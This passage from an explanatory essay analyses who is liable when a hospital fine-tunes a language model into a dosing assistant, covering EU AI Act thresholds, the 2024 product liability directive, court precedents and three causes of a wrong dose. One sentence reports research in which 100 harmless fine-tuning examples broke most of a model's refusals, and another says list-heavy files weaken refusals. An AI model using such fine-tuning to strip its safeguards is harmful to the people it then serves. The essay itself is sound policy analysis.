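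The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies such a model takes on these duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

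The hospital would come nowhere near this threshold. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of weights and T the number of tokens in the training text, counting repeats. If the hospital trained Llama-3.1-8B three times on 20,000 notes of 500 tokens each, C would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is about 170,000 times the hospital's figure. The hospital would be the provider of its assistant but not of the model inside it.

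The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures effort rather than danger. He et al. broke most of a model's refusals with only 100 well-chosen harmless examples.

### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. According to a European Parliament summary, the new rules extend the definition of a product to software and apply to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* lists the same date as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law.

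A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury and damage to private property, so the hospital could not use the directive to recover its own financial losses.

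However, the hospital could easily be the defendant. The directive's definition of a manufacturer, as quoted by the legal information service DataGuidance, includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. In *Veedfald* (2001), a precedent under the old rules, a Danish hospital flushed a donated kidney with a fluid made in another hospital's pharmacy, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The EU's Court of Justice held that the hospitals' owner could be liable, even though nobody had sold the fluid and public funds had paid for the treatment.

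The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The base model is fairly clearly a component of the assistant. A training service is a harder case, because the service ends before anybody uses the assistant, but its effects remain in the weights. Courts will have to settle this. A component maker can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the final product's design or the final manufacturer's instructions.

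The training notes are probably not a product. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, which fits the court's judgment in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A contractor who sold the hospital a file of wrong doses might escape liability under this directive for the same reason, but not ordinary claims for negligence or breach of contract. The hospital would find that argument harder to make, because its assistant is software and therefore a product.

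Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service also counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. DataGuidance notes that software updates and an AI system's continuous learning can count as substantial modifications. So if the hospital retrained an older assistant in 2027, the new rules could apply to that assistant. A modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. This defence works for someone who replaced the brakes on a car with a faulty airbag, but it is harder to use after fine-tuning, which can change the model's answers on any subject.

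A contract cannot limit this liability to the injured person. If the hospital and the seller are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the two then divide it between themselves. Their contract can affect that division. The directive expressly lets a small software company and the final manufacturer agree that the software company will not have to contribute. The directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its product is liable for any defects the software causes in that product.

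### Three causes of one wrong dose

Suppose a bug in the seller's training code drops decimal points, so the model learns 50 mg from notes that read 5.0 mg. The hospital has a commitment to its original file and can prove that the notes were right. The patient can claim against the hospital as manufacturer, and perhaps against the seller. If the hospital pays, the contract determines how much it can recover from the seller. Under terms like those of Thinking Machines, the seller would repay little more than the hospital's fees unless the hospital could show something as serious as gross negligence. Under Microsoft's clause, the hospital might also have to pay for Microsoft's defence.

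**Flawed data.** Suppose the seller's code works but a clerk typed 50 for 5. The contracts make the hospital responsible for its data, and the seller could use its logs to show that it trained on the file it received. The patient would claim against the hospital. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a breach of Article 10 could also help the patient, because a court may presume a product defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The outcome could change if the seller's own tool introduced the error when converting the notes into example pairs, but the hospital would need records of the file before and after conversion to prove it.

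In the last case, the notes are accurate and the code has no bugs, but many of the notes are old. Their outdated drug names lead this particular base model to answer as if it were 2006. It recommends a dose that doctors no longer use, for a drug that appears nowhere in the notes. The seller did not know about the drug names, and the hospital did not know how they would affect the model.

None of these contracts specifically addresses such a case, but the disclaimers and the customer's indemnity leave the cost with the hospital. If a seller applied AWS's copyright test to safety, the hospital would still bear the cost, because the original model would not have made the mistake.

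Under the product liability directive, the hospital's failure to foresee the problem is no defence. The directive does allow a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, but that depends on what experts could have found out. Researchers have already published the experiment with outdated bird names, and a few questions about recent guidelines would have exposed the fault, so the hospital would probably lose. The seller might well avoid liability, because neither its base model nor its training service was clearly defective on its own.

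### Who should pay

The argument for holding the seller responsible starts with its control over the training method, the default settings and often the base model. Google keeps the intellectual property rights in models that customers have tuned from its own. The seller also knows more than any one customer. After thousands of jobs, it may have noticed that files full of numbered lists weaken refusals, while each hospital trains one model and sees one result. It can also spread the cost of tests and compensation over all its customers.

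Each of these points has a reply. Many sellers offer other companies' models and don't know what safety data went into them. A seller that has handled thousands of files cannot tell from that experience whether this hospital's doses are right, and privacy rules may keep it from checking. Spreading the cost makes careful customers pay for careless ones. A seller that had to cover every injury might refuse to serve hospitals, including those where a good assistant would prevent more errors than it caused.

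The argument for holding the customer responsible is that it controls the data and how the assistant is used. The hospital's pharmacists know the right doses. The hospital decides whether a doctor checks each answer and whether the children's ward can use the assistant, and it gets most of the benefit. This argument is convincing for typing errors but much weaker for side effects that nobody can see by reading the file, because controlling the data helps little if the customer can't tell what the data will do. A small clinic also has no realistic chance of renegotiating a cloud company's terms.

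In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. On this view, the seller should pay for bugs in its code and the hospital for wrong doses in its notes. Current contracts do make the hospital pay for wrong doses, but they don't make the seller pay for bugs.

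The unforeseen combination is harder, because both parties must act to avoid it. The seller can run a large general test on every tuned model at little expense, since it writes the questions only once. The hospital can also supply questions about its own doses and wards at little expense. A contract could assign each party its half of the test and make a party that skipped its half pay for any harm that half would have caught. For cases where both did their part and the model still hurt somebody, they could agree beforehand how to split the loss, or insure against it.

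The seller would then be paying for harm it could not have prevented, but the hospital could not have prevented it either, and it pays the whole amount under the present terms. Unlike the hospital, the seller can also use what it learns from the accident to protect the next customer.
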